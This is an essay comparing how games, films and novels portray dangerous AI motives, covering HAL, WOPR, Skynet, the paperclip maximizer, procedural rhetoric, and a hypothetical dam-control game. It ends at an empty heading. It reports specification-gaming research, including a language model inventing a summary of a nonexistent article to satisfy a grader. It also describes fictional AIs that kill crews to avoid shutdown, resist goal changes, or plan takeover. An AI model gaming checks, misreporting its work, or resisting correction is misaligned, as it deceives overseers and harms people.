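# How Video Games Present the Risk from Intelligent Machines, Compared with Film and Novels

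## What games add to stories about dangerous machines

Intelligent machines that harm people are a common subject of science fiction. Most of the famous ones come from films and novels, such as the HAL 9000 computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but games have added others, including GLaDOS in *Portal* (2007) and P03 in *Inscryption* (2021). Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a real machine could do damage while pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. Audiences may take ideas about real machines from fictional ones, including ideas about what a machine could want and why. A video game may leave them with different ideas than a film or novel would, because it has rules and usually a goal, and someone has to play it.

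### One computer, told three ways

In Stanley Kubrick's film of *2001* (1968), HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. It reports a fault in the ship's antenna, the report appears to be wrong, and the astronauts Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, then kills Poole, cuts the life support of the hibernating crew and locks Bowman out of the ship, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. The audience sees a glowing lens and hears a calm voice, but has to guess at HAL's reasons.

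In the novel *2001*, which he wrote alongside the film, Arthur C. Clarke explains that HAL exists to give people full and accurate information but has orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. Clarke can also describe HAL's thoughts and feelings, which a camera can't record. LitCharts' *2001*, a study guide to the novel, quotes a passage in which concealing the truth gives HAL a feeling "of what, in a human being, would have been called guilt". HAL panics when it is threatened with disconnection because it doesn't know that one can wake from sleep.

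In *Observation* (2019), by the Scottish studio No Code, the player is SAM, the computer of a crippled space station, and helps the only astronaut it can find. The studio's announcement, PlayStation Blog's *Observation Flips the Perspective on Sci-Fi Adventure, Out on PS4 This May* (2019), gives the original pitch as "2001, only you play as HAL". The player looks through the station's cameras, operates its hatches and systems, and has to find out how each of them works. In an early version, players opened a door by looking at it and pressing a button. The director, Jon McKellan, says in Gamasutra's *Making the player the AI in outer space thriller Observation* that this felt "way too human", so SAM must first pair with the door, as Bluetooth devices do.

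*Observation* has its own plot, and SAM does not simply repeat HAL's crime, but a game could lead players to commit it. In a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Clarke explains that with the crew dead, HAL could obey both of its instructions, to report truthfully and to keep the secret. A designer could recreate this conflict by penalizing every false answer and every leaked secret while giving no points for keeping the crew alive. Whenever an astronaut asked about the mission, the player would lose points whatever they replied. A player seeking a high score would eventually notice, without being told, that killing the crew avoids these penalties.

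### Four differences

The most obvious difference between this imagined game and the other two tellings is that the player acts. Kubrick's audience watches HAL lock the door, while the player has to think of locking it and then do it. Gonzalo Frasca (2003), in *Simulation versus Narrative*, drew the same contrast using a workers' strike. The strikers lose in Émile Zola's novel *Germinal* and win in Ken Loach's film *Bread and Roses*, though in the film their leader is deported. Frasca then imagines a strategy game in which the player organizes the strike. The outcome depends partly on how well the player organizes and partly on events outside the player's control, such as a spy among the workers.

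Games also differ from films and novels in that replaying them can produce different events, and this difference may be more useful for questions about machines. HAL reads the astronauts' lips in every viewing of *2001*, but a player who runs the strike again can see the boss call the police in one session and a rival challenge the leadership in the next. Frasca thinks that understanding a simulation requires this repetition, and that it gives designers an advantage over authors. A game designer can convey the odds of winning a strike by making it hard to win, while a novelist would have to write five or six novels and let readers average the outcomes. Similarly, *2001* establishes that a computer might kill its crew, but a game that players could restart with different orders for HAL might show which orders lead to the killings.

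A game can end in several ways, whereas Zola decided that the strike would fail before anyone opened the book. The difference is one of degree, though. Frasca grants that designers can write fixed events into a game and that they keep final control over what can happen. A game like *Observation* is closer to a film than its pitch suggests. McKellan describes it as "still a linear story", with freedom in how the player uses the station along the way.

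Finally, a player has to work out the rules to progress. A viewer who completely misunderstands HAL can still finish *2001*, but a player who cannot work out how SAM connects to a door stays in the same room. McKellan says that the puzzles are not especially difficult and that exploring the interface is part of them. However, the player learns rules that the designer made, which may or may not resemble those of a real machine.

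### Objectives and the machines that pursue them

An *objective* is a goal that a system or player has to reach, or a quantity it has to increase. In the imagined HAL game, the objective is the score. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for actions that raise a score, regardless of what the score leaves out. HAL's score doesn't include the crew's lives, so an optimizer in HAL's place would have no reason to protect them and some reason not to. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what a machine pursues and what the people who built or use it want.

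Misalignment often appears as *specification gaming*, in which a machine satisfies the literal wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Their main example is a robot arm learning by trial and error to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers who trained it rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block into place is difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. Krakovna and colleagues blame the objective rather than the learning method. They add that a better optimizer may find an odd solution that a worse one would have missed, so writing the objective correctly can matter more as machines improve.

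The arm has nothing that corresponds to HAL's guilt or fear. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also game their instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested them in eight settings. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but developers or users did not intend it. In one setting, a model had to complete a batch of tasks, one of which came as an empty file, and had information showing that the program marking its work would check little beyond the format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Every model tested gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards successful reasoning, and the rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between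 32% and 170%.

Researchers also use small games to study how a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes text versions of simple grid puzzles, each with a score that the agent can see and a hidden one that includes safety. Language models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. In a puzzle about whether an agent lets people interrupt it, some did well on the hidden score too, but only because they had misunderstood the puzzle. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a machine's motives from its behavior, as film audiences do with HAL.

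The best-known story about an optimizer comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom imagines that well-meaning programmers caused this by making a mistake in the design of the goal system. He wanted to discourage readers from assuming that an artificial mind would have human motives. His later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the underlying general idea that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goal it could have.

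People disagree about which mistake the paperclips illustrate. Many readers assume that somebody told the machine to make paperclips. According to an entry at LessWrong, an online forum that has long covered AI risk, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has since said that in the original lesson, people give the machine some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. Games tend to present the popular version, because a designer normally has to tell players what they are trying to do. A player told to "make paperclips" starts from a wrong instruction and never sees how a machine might arrive at a wrong goal by itself.

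### System and guise

Understanding what a game conveys about machines requires knowing which part of the game conveys it. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) borrows the game scholar Jonas Linderoth's distinction between a game's *system*, which is its rules and mechanics, and its *guise*, which is the fictional setting laid over them. In *Super Mario Bros.* the guise is a plumber in a magical kingdom full of dangerous turtles. The system is a set of procedures for gravity, collisions, enemies that follow set routes and a countdown clock. These procedures continue when the player puts the controller down. If Nintendo redrew the plumber as a fox and the turtles as hedgehogs, every jump would still need the same timing.

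A game's guise can change its meaning even when its system stays the same. Frasca gives the example of changing only the appearance of the characters in *Quake*, a shooting game, so that the two sides become Israelis and Palestinians. The rules would be identical, but the game would carry an entirely different political meaning.

Much the same could be true of a game about a murderous computer. If the computer attacks in the same patterns as a dragon in another game, it is a machine only in appearance, and players learn roughly as much about it as they would from a film poster. In the opposite case, a game's rules and fiction both describe an optimizer. Schmalzer's example is *Universal Paperclips* (2017), designed by Frank Lantz, in which the player takes the role of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

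### Three claims about play

People who admire such games tend to make three claims in one breath:

- Rules can express a machine's motives.
- Playing an optimizer shows what optimizing is like from inside.
- Play therefore gives an understanding that watching or reading cannot.

A game can express a machine's motives through its rules without having the player act as the machine. A game in which the player fights HAL, for example, could do this. But the two ideas are easily merged. According to Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to Observation*, that game makes players learn to navigate by camera and "figure out how an artificial intelligence thinks", which treats using the machine's controls and understanding its mind as parts of the same task.

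One can test whether a game's rules express a motive by changing the game. (The scholar Ian Bogost calls persuasion through rules procedural rhetoric.) One could remove the spaceship and the names from the imagined HAL game and give it to people who have never heard of *2001*. If they can still identify the goal of the machine they control, the rules express it without help from the artwork. One could also add a large scoring bonus for each living astronaut and see whether killing stops being the best strategy. Whether the rules resemble the behaviour of actual optimizers is a separate question, to be checked against cases like the flipped Lego block.

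Lantz told Vice that an addictive game gives first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". This is plausible as a claim about people. Researchers could test it by asking players to talk while playing and checking whether they stop mentioning, or minding, the things that the score leaves out.

Lantz's idea is much harder to support as a claim about machines. Schmalzer, who builds on it, concedes that a player never has the computer's own perspective, because the screen, buttons and readable numbers are there for humans and the computer doesn't need them for its own operations. Bostrom warned that the inner life of an artificial mind, "if it has one", might be quite unlike ours. This difficulty is part of the plot of *Observation*. The game's announcement describes curiosity and mistakes as things an AI should not exhibit, and treats the player's curiosity and mistakes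 as the sign that SAM has become self-aware. Human traits appear in the machine there, which is nearly the reverse of what Lantz describes. Players' reports can't settle what optimizing is like for an optimizer, or whether it is like anything.

Gamasutra's *Observation's AI is a brilliant narrative device* praises No Code for telling a story that only a video game can, though this is a critic's judgement and not a finding about audiences. Yudkowsky, who writes novels as well as essays on AI, thinks prose can also convey experience. In an interview with John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he says that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience", and that a reader can get from a story the feel of a way of reasoning. (He calls films about AI "universally awful", with *Ex Machina* the nearest to an exception.)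 If he is right about prose, a game could give its players a real sense of optimization, but a novel could do the same for its readers.

Only a comparison could show whether games teach something about dangerous machines that stories cannot. Researchers would randomly assign people to play a game, watch a recording of somebody else playing it, or read a story with the same events. The recording matters most because, as Frasca points out, a film and a simulation can look identical to an onlooker, so a player and a viewer of the same session differ in little except who acted. Researchers would then give everyone an unfamiliar case, telling them how the Lego arm earned its reward and asking them to predict what it did with the block. Researchers have run similar experiments with games on other subjects. High sales, or players' reports that a game changed how they think, would not answer the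 question, since nobody knows what the same people would have learned from a good short story. If readers of even one story predicted the flipped block as often as players did, that would refute the claim that stories cannot teach this, though games might still teach it more reliably.

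## How film and novels show machine motives

A film has to show a machine's motives through images and sound, so filmmakers tend to give intelligent machines a body, a face or at least a voice. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 researchers, communicators and policymakers, gives several reasons for this: people take humans as the model of an intelligent being, fictional robots usually do human jobs, and stories tend to be about human actors in human dramas. Even a machine without a body usually acquires one. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023), the villain is the Entity, a program spread across the world's networks, and a human agent fights Tom Cruise's character on the roof of a train on its behalf.

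A plot also needs an adversary, and a two-hour film needs a climax in which that adversary can lose. Games have a similar need, which is one reason their robots are so easy to beat. Sarah Connor crushes the terminator in a hydraulic press, and Bowman removes HAL's memory modules one at a time. A machine that quietly achieved its goal would leave the film without such a climax. Studios also have a financial reason to repeat this kind of story. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski's complaint that studios approve films on the basis of past films, which helps to explain how *The Terminator* grew into a series lasting decades. These habits depend partly on culture. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a friendly robot cat from Japanese fiction.

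Giving a machine a body leads audiences to read human motives into it. *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (Baker, 2024) quotes Bostrom's warning that anthropomorphizing superintelligence is "a most fecund source of misconceptions". For example, an actor who plays a robot with a cold stare suggests that the robot feels contempt.

### The Terminator, 2001 and WarGames

*The Terminator* (1984) spends only a few seconds on why the machines went to war. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah that a defence computer "got smart" and saw all people as a threat. Baker says the computer, Skynet, gains self-awareness, but that detail comes from the 1991 sequel, in which its operators panic and try to switch it off. Its motive is therefore survival. Unlike with Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, the audience never learns what further goal Skynet's survival would serve.

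The robot that Skynet sends is a better picture of an optimizer. Its one objective is to kill Sarah Connor. It knows little more than her name and city, so it tears the page from a phone book and starts killing the Sarah Connors in the order listed. Reese warns that nobody can bargain with it and that it feels no pity. It does exactly what Skynet wants, so it is misaligned with humanity but not with its maker.

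In *2001* the trouble starts with an instruction, although Kubrick leaves the audience to work this out. HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything odd about the mission. Bowman suspects a psychological test, and a moment later HAL announces the fault in the antenna. Much later, as Bowman finishes disconnecting HAL, a recorded briefing starts to play and reveals that only HAL, of all those on board, knew the purpose of the voyage. A viewer who connects these scenes can reach something close to the explanation Clarke gives in print. Many viewers will instead conclude that the computer went mad, which the film also allows.

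*WarGames* (1983) is the clearest of the three. After some missile officers refuse to turn their keys in a drill, the American military hands the launch process to a computer called WOPR, which constantly simulates nuclear wars to find the best strategy. A teenager, David Lightman, dials into it by accident, mistakes it for a games company's computer and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War". WOPR starts to play, putting simulated Soviet missiles on the screens of the real command centre. After David hangs up, it phones him back to continue. When he asks what its primary goal is, it answers that it is to win the game. It then begins searching for the launch codes it needs to finish.

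WOPR is dangerous because it has a badly chosen objective and cannot tell a simulation from a war, not because it is malicious or wants to survive. David and WOPR's designer stop it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it finds that neither side can win. It then tests its war plans in the same way and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". The ending is a little convenient, because WOPR finds that nuclear war does badly by the objective it already had, so nobody has to correct that objective. If one plan had ended in a narrow American victory, WOPR would have had a reason to launch.

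WOPR is a cabinet with flashing lights, but the film gives it a voice. The voice first comes from a speech synthesizer in David's bedroom, and later it somehow comes out of the command centre too.

In other films, too, the danger comes from the machine's rules. Dorfling (2020), in *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, reads *I, Robot* (2004) as a story about robots whose built-in safety rules lead to harm. The central computer concludes that its duty to protect humans justifies ruling them. In *M3GAN* (2022), an engineer tells a robot doll to protect her niece from physical and emotional harm, and the doll kills a neighbour's dog, the neighbour and a bully. Both films end with a fight against a robot, but the fight follows from an instruction that somebody could have written better.

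### Counting the machines

Researchers who survey AI films mostly record what the machine is like or whether it helps or harms people. IMDb listed 186 feature films from 2014 to 2024 under the tag "artificial intelligence". A researcher who classified the most popular one from each year found mostly helpers up to 2019, such as the robots in *Interstellar* and the software in Spider-Man's suit. Manipulative or threatening systems were more common from 2020. Eleven films classified by one person cannot establish a trend, and five of them feature Marvel superheroes, whose computers tend to be helpful.

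The coding also groups dissimilar machines. Ultron, the villain of the 2015 *Avengers* film, comes from a peacekeeping program and concludes that peace requires the end of humanity, yet it has the same label, "manipulation–threat", as the social media algorithms in *Don't Look Up*. The totals don't show which threats began with an objective that somebody chose.

Larger surveys also don't count how often a machine does harm because it pursues the goal it was given. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's effects, describes work by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues that sorted 115 AIs from science fiction films into humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Pintér takes this variety as evidence that critics who see only crude robots on screen are oversimplifying. The Royal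 Society reports an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or its loss, to be a recurring motif in films about AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal went through 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each paired with a fear, such as dominance with uprising. These categories describe people's feelings about machines rather than the machines' motives. Without a count of motives, the claim that cinema is mostly killer robots remains an impression in that respect.

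Films of 2025 and 2026 still give machines bodies and heroes deadlines. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity takes over the world's nuclear arsenals one country at a time. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) gives the doll a new body so that she can fight a military android. *Mercy* (2026) deals more directly with objectives. A detective accused of killing his wife has ninety minutes to persuade an AI judge, played by Rebecca Ferguson, to lower its estimate of the probability that he did it. The film displays the estimate throughout, so the audience can see which evidence changes it, but it still gives the machine a human face.

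### Whether films change what viewers think

Experiments have found less evidence that films shape beliefs about real machines than commentators tend to assume. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 people, mostly students, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing thief and his care robot, or a science fiction film without robots. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* rated their idea of what such robots are for as clearer, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the gap was nearly as large two weeks later. They were no more willing overall to use such a robot, though Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Because viewers rated the clarity of their own ideas, a film with a wrong picture of robots could have raised the ratings just as much.

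A larger experiment reminded people of films instead of showing them any. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who describe it at Good Authority, a political science site, surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and called the weapons "killer robots" for some of them. Before raising the subject, they asked half the respondents about the science fiction they had seen. Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially after the reminder. But Carpenter and Young could not assign how much science fiction people had watched, and people who already distrust machines may simply enjoy films that match their views.

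Surveys that only compare fans with other people contradict one another. A 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans, which Pintér summarizes, linked science fiction viewing with more fear of robots and AI. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, a preliminary study of visitors to a London cinema event, found that those who had seen more robot films liked robots better. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a national panel of Americans and found that science fiction viewing alone did not predict support for AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology.

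Fiction can also shift opinions other than the ones people worry about. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found in three experiments that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, but did not reduce their trust in politics. Those stories were not specifically about AI. In the experiments about robots and weapons, the researchers measured clarity, willingness and opposition. They did not test beliefs about motives, which would require asking people to explain why a machine had acted as it did.

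### Inside the machine, on the page

A novel can include a machine without a body because nothing has to be filmed or acted. The Royal Society lists several such machines, among them the system that runs human life in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the mainframe in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the benevolent Minds that govern Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. A writer can also narrate how the machine reasons.

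Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) consists largely of lectures by a computer. The American military builds Golem as a strategist, but it loses interest in war and agrees to talk to scientists instead. It tells them it has no personality but adopts one for conversation. In its lecture on humanity, it argues that living bodies are only messengers for the genetic code, which persists by being copied. The book gives an inside view of an alien intelligence, but Golem is a poor example of an optimizer because it abandons the one objective its makers gave it. Evolution, as Golem describes it, is the process in the book that most resembles optimization.

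Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016) shows a machine's motives from the inside. The narrator, Face, is one of several minds that share a robot called Socrates, each with a single purpose. Face wants to understand humans and win their adoration, while its siblings want things like knowledge or safety. They bid against each other for control of the body, using an internal currency. When Socrates says something kind, a film audience would see a friendly robot, but the novel's reader knows what Face expected to gain from the remark and what it paid its siblings for the chance to make it. This can be unsettling even when Face isn't lying or cruel, because it treats people well only as long as that brings adoration.

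Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) follows a machine that acquires a goal nobody chose. An automated search at a technology company produces a model that learns to seek reward. Its training text includes an old discussion of an AI called Clippy that turns on its makers. The model considers whether it might be Clippy, works out that if it is, taking over would bring far more reward than its present task, and acts accordingly. Branwen links many of the steps to real research papers, so sceptical readers can check the ones they doubt.

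Harms's and Branwen's stories are hard to reconcile with the claim that only play can show optimization from inside. Their readers follow an optimizer from its goal to its plan, including the options it rejects, and *Crystal Society* does this for a whole novel. Face thinks in fluent English for a human reader, which no real system need do, but a game makes the same kind of concession when it gives the player buttons and readable numbers. The narrower claim that people understand this reasoning better when they have to do it themselves may still be true, but only experiments can test it.

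### Are viewers and readers passive?

Advocates of games often call film and prose passive, an idea with a long history in media theory. Dorfling quotes Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who wrote that "no independent thinking must be expected from the audience". Later theorists mostly disagreed. Stuart Hall argued that people may accept the meaning a work invites, adapt it to their own experience, or reject it.

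Audiences' comments on AI films are closer to Hall's account. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*. Fifty mentioned science fiction unprompted, and some described a bad future only with "Like the Matrix!" or a similar phrase. But only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others found some truth in it and attributed its exaggeration to the need for drama. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so unfair to it.

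The students were less independent of films when they imagined the future. They described disasters in detail and good futures only vaguely, and one said they felt the influence of *The Terminator* despite never having seen it. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that films can limit what people are able to imagine even when people don't believe them. They also point out that someone may dismiss a real concern about AI because it sounds like a film plot. Films likewise gave Dorfling's respondents images of AI more than an understanding of it. Of those who answered about *I, Robot*, 63% said it had not improved their understanding of AI and 11% said it had, but about half had thought of the film when AI came up elsewhere.

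Audiences can think actively about a machine's motives, so it is wrong to call them "passive" if that means their minds are idle. A viewer of *WarGames* who expects the danger to end when David hangs up is predicting what the machine wants, and learns that the prediction was wrong when the phone rings. A viewer of *2001* who connects the secret briefing to the antenna has made a harder inference than many games require. A player who follows an arrow to the next objective may think less than either viewer.

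The word is accurate only in the limited sense that nothing the audience thinks can change what the machine does. Readers of *Crystal Society* can ask what Face would do if frightening people were an easier way to win adoration, but they must answer the question themselves or hope that Harms does.

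## How rules can make an argument

A reader cannot change Face's situation to see what it would do, but a player can often do this with a game character, because the rules produce a response to whatever the player tries. Ian Bogost, a game scholar and designer, argues that designers can use such rules to persuade people. In his 2007 book *Persuasive Games*, he named this *procedural rhetoric*, meaning persuasion "through rule-based representations and interactions" instead of through words or pictures. The book opens with *Tenure*, a 1975 program by Owen Gaede in which the player is a newly hired schoolteacher whose social, educational and professional goals conflict. Bogost interprets the program as an argument that personal politics affect how teachers teach.

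Bogost (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, gives a fuller example from *Animal Crossing*, a Nintendo game about moving to a village of cartoon animals. His account breaks down into five steps:

1. The designer picks a real process, in this case household debt.
2. The designer models it in rules, which leave a lot out. The player owes a mortgage to the village shopkeeper, Tom Nook, but pays no compound interest.
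3. The player acts within the range of moves that the rules allow, which Bogost calls the *possibility space*. Money from selling fish and insects can go towards furniture or towards the house.
4. The rules respond. Paying off the house brings the offer of a bigger one, which has room for more furniture and comes with a bigger debt. After a large payment, Nook also closes his shop and reopens it as a grander one.
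5. The player infers a claim about the real process, for example that extra space makes people want more things to fill it, or that their debts make lenders rich.

Bogost's son, then five, soon noticed the dilemma in the third and fourth steps. The fifth step is less certain because the designer can't make the inference for the player. Bogost acknowledges that designers sometimes make claims this way without meaning to.

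The theory also applies outside games. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) applies it to the procedures people follow when they look things up in libraries and with chatbots. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to language models trained on people's judgements of their answers.

### The McDonald's Video Game

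Bogost's best-known example is the *McDonald's Video Game*, a satire by the Italian project Molleindustria. It came out in Italian at the end of 2005 and in English soon after, and Flash Museum's *McDonald's Video Game* credits it with millions of plays. The player runs the whole company, from pasture and feedlot to restaurant and head office. Molleindustria's *McDonald's videogame, management simulation of a fast food giant* (2006) explains that the project chose this medium because, if business is metaphorically a game, a video game is the ideal place to represent it.

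Most of the rules below come from Bogost's description. Short (2007), in *McDonald's Videogame*, adds that an overgrazed pasture eventually can't recover, and the Indianapolis Business Journal describes how the restaurant works. The right-hand column lists the claims a player could reasonably infer from each rule.

| Rule | Claim |
|---|---|
| Fields are scarce. The player can get more by bribing a governor to hand over local people's cropland, or by bulldozing rainforest and villages. | Cheap beef depends on taking land from people who already use it. |
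| A field that the player uses for too many years without a rest turns to waste. | The industry destroys land that it needs. |
| Hormones fatten cows faster. Feed made from animal by-products is cheaper but makes disease more likely. | The company saves money by passing risks on to its customers. |
| Destroying a sick cow loses its meat. Selling the meat may bring complaints and fines. | Food safety costs money, so managers have a reason to neglect it. |
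| Kitchen staff sometimes spit in the food. The player can praise, scold or fire them, but firing people annoys local politicians. | The company treats its workers as a problem to manage. |
| Head office can corrupt health officers, politicians and a climatologist, but has to keep doing so. | Corruption is a running cost of the business. |

Each of these claims is fairly modest. The overall argument comes from combining the rules with the losing condition, bankruptcy. According to the Center for Artistic Activism's *Actipedia Revisited McDonald's Videogame* (2015), players who try to run the company ethically go bankrupt. Bogost therefore reads the game as an argument that the fast food business requires corruption. But he also points out that some of the worst options, such as destroying villages, bring only a marginal profit. Some abuses in the game are thus necessary and others merely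 tempting, and players have to work out which are which from the company's accounts.

A film about the same company would probably need a greedy executive to explain the harm, but the game doesn't, because even a player who dislikes McDonald's and cares about rainforests faces the same costs as anyone else. Its argument is that the incentives cause the harm, and somebody who accepts this would not expect a kinder executive to change much.

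### Giving a machine a motive through its score

A designer can use the same method to describe how a mind works. Nelson (2012), in *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, gives an early example, Robert Abelson's "Goldwater machine". This program simulated the views of Barry Goldwater, a candidate in the 1964 American presidential election, and its responses blamed communists for whatever event a user entered. Nelson interprets the satire as a claim that Goldwater's own thinking followed a simple script that led to the same conclusion on every issue.

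A score can express the motive of a dangerous machine. Suppose that the player controls a computer that manages a dam, under these rules:

- The game lasts twenty turns, and ten units of water arrive in each.
- Every unit that the player sends through the turbines earns one point.
- A village of eighty people needs four units a turn, and one person dies for each unit it goes short.
- The player tries to score as many points as possible.

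Sending all the water through the turbines earns 200 points and kills the whole village by the last turn, while supplying the village in full earns 120 points and kills nobody. From the second rule, the player learns that the machine's goal is power. The machine gets no points for the villagers, so it has no reason to give them water that it could turn into power, though no rule makes it hate or fear them. A designer can therefore express indifference by leaving something out of the score. Bogost made this point more generally in *Unit Operations* (2006), writing that interpreting a game depends "as much or more on what the simulation excludes" as on what it includes.

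Indifference is hard to film because an audience that saw a computer cut off a village's water would probably suspect malice, and a director who wanted to rule that out would need somebody to explain it. The game can separate indifference from malice with one extra rule. If a storm brings fourteen units of water in a single turn and the turbines can take only ten, a machine that earned points for deaths would pour the other four away. The machine in this game scores the same whether it pours them away or gives them to the village, so a player who is trying to win can save four people without losing any points.

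Saving the villagers becomes the machine's best strategy only when each survivor is worth more than one point, because each unit that goes to the village saves one life but lowers the score by one point. If each survivor is worth half a point at the end of the game, saving everybody earns 160 points and letting them die earns 200. A designer could therefore include the villagers in the score and still get the same deaths.

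The score can also produce apparent kindness. Suppose survivors are again worth no points, but the villagers maintain the turbines, which stop if a turn begins with fewer than forty people alive. The best strategy is to keep forty of them alive until the last turn and then cut off their water, because a later breakdown would not lower the score. Somebody who watched only the first nineteen turns might think the machine cared about the people it was keeping alive.

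All of this assumes the player wants points. A player who feels sorry for the villagers can supply them from the first turn and finish with 120 points. They will still see how many points they gave up, and can work out that a machine playing for points would have acted differently. But a player who ignores the score learns very little about the machine's motive.

### Do designers or players decide what a game means?

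In *Against Procedurality* (2011), Miguel Sicart argues that Bogost and his followers neglect what players bring to a game. He reads them as locating a game's meaning in its rules, so that players only complete a message the designer wrote beforehand. He calls this *instrumental play* because it serves a purpose someone else has already set. He also uses Adorno and Horkheimer's complaint about passive audiences to criticize this view of games. Sicart argues that players bring their own values, reinterpret or drop rules, and often use the rules as an excuse to spend time with other people.

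Sicart also finds evidence against the theory in how its supporters behave. Rod Humble made *The Marriage*, an abstract game meant to express what a marriage is like through rules alone, and then published an explanation of the rules and their meaning. Jason Rohrer did something similar for *Passage*, although he said players could interpret it in several ways. Sicart asks why anyone would need these statements if the rules contained the meaning.

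The question is fair, but designers' statements show only that they doubted whether players would understand. Painters and poets explain their work too. Sicart himself grants that analysing rules is useful, and asks that each analysis also examine how people play.

Nelson replies that Sicart conflates the complaint that rules carry less meaning than Bogost thinks with the complaint that some games leave players no room to create their own meaning. The second complaint could only be true if those games' rules carry a great deal of meaning. Nelson suspects that Sicart mainly dislikes preachy games. He cites the moral of *WarGames* as a heavy-handed lesson and points out that pamphlets and films can be just as heavy-handed as games.

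Other replies are more conciliatory. First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* denies that the theory ignores players or story. Buckenham, in *The usefulness of proceedurality*, largely agrees with Sicart but values the theory as a practical model for making meaningful games. Klabbers, reviewing Bogost's book in *Game Studies*, argues that meaning comes from the interplay between player and game, and warns that a persuasive game can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect. The two sides seem closer than their titles suggest, since the last of Bogost's five steps already depends on the player. Sicart is right that a designer can't guarantee the result, but that doesn't mean the rules have no influence on it.

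Nelson adds that rules can have consequences nobody planned. Neither side had said much about this, as both tend to discuss simple games that their designers fully understand. The machine that saves forty villagers and then abandons them is a small example. A designer could easily write the maintenance rule to protect the village without noticing what it implies for the last turn.

In *America's Army*, a shooting game that the US Army released in 2002 to attract recruits, a player who shoots the drill sergeant immediately sees their character in a cell at Fort Leavenworth, where somebody plays a mournful harmonica. Bogost takes this as an argument for the chain of command. Løvlie (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Persuasive Games*, considers Bogost's theory too prescriptive as a basis for describing how a game persuades. He instead compares *America's Army* with two commercial shooting games, assuming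 that many of the differences serve the Army's purpose, especially those that make the game less fun.

In *America's Army*, players must finish a training course before they can fight online. They move slowly, and once killed they may wait up to ten minutes to rejoin, compared with fifteen seconds in *Battlefield 2*. They can't choose to fight against the United States, because each team sees itself in American uniforms and the other team as the enemy. Løvlie notes that because both teams must obey the same rules of engagement, the game portrays America's enemies as no less scrupulous than its own soldiers. The Army probably didn't mean to argue this.

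The game also tells players to avoid injuring civilians, although most of its missions contain none. An order to protect people who aren't there doesn't restrict the player, just as a rule against harming the villagers wouldn't restrict the dam computer if the designer removed the village. *Speaking Through Omission*, a later paper by Løvlie, argues that the game's maps persuade mainly through what they leave out or simplify. Løvlie finds the same rhetoric in maps that players made, and takes this as a sign that the propaganda had some success. But people who build maps for *America's Army* are presumably among its keenest fans, and may have agreed with the Army before they played.

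### What players take from the rules

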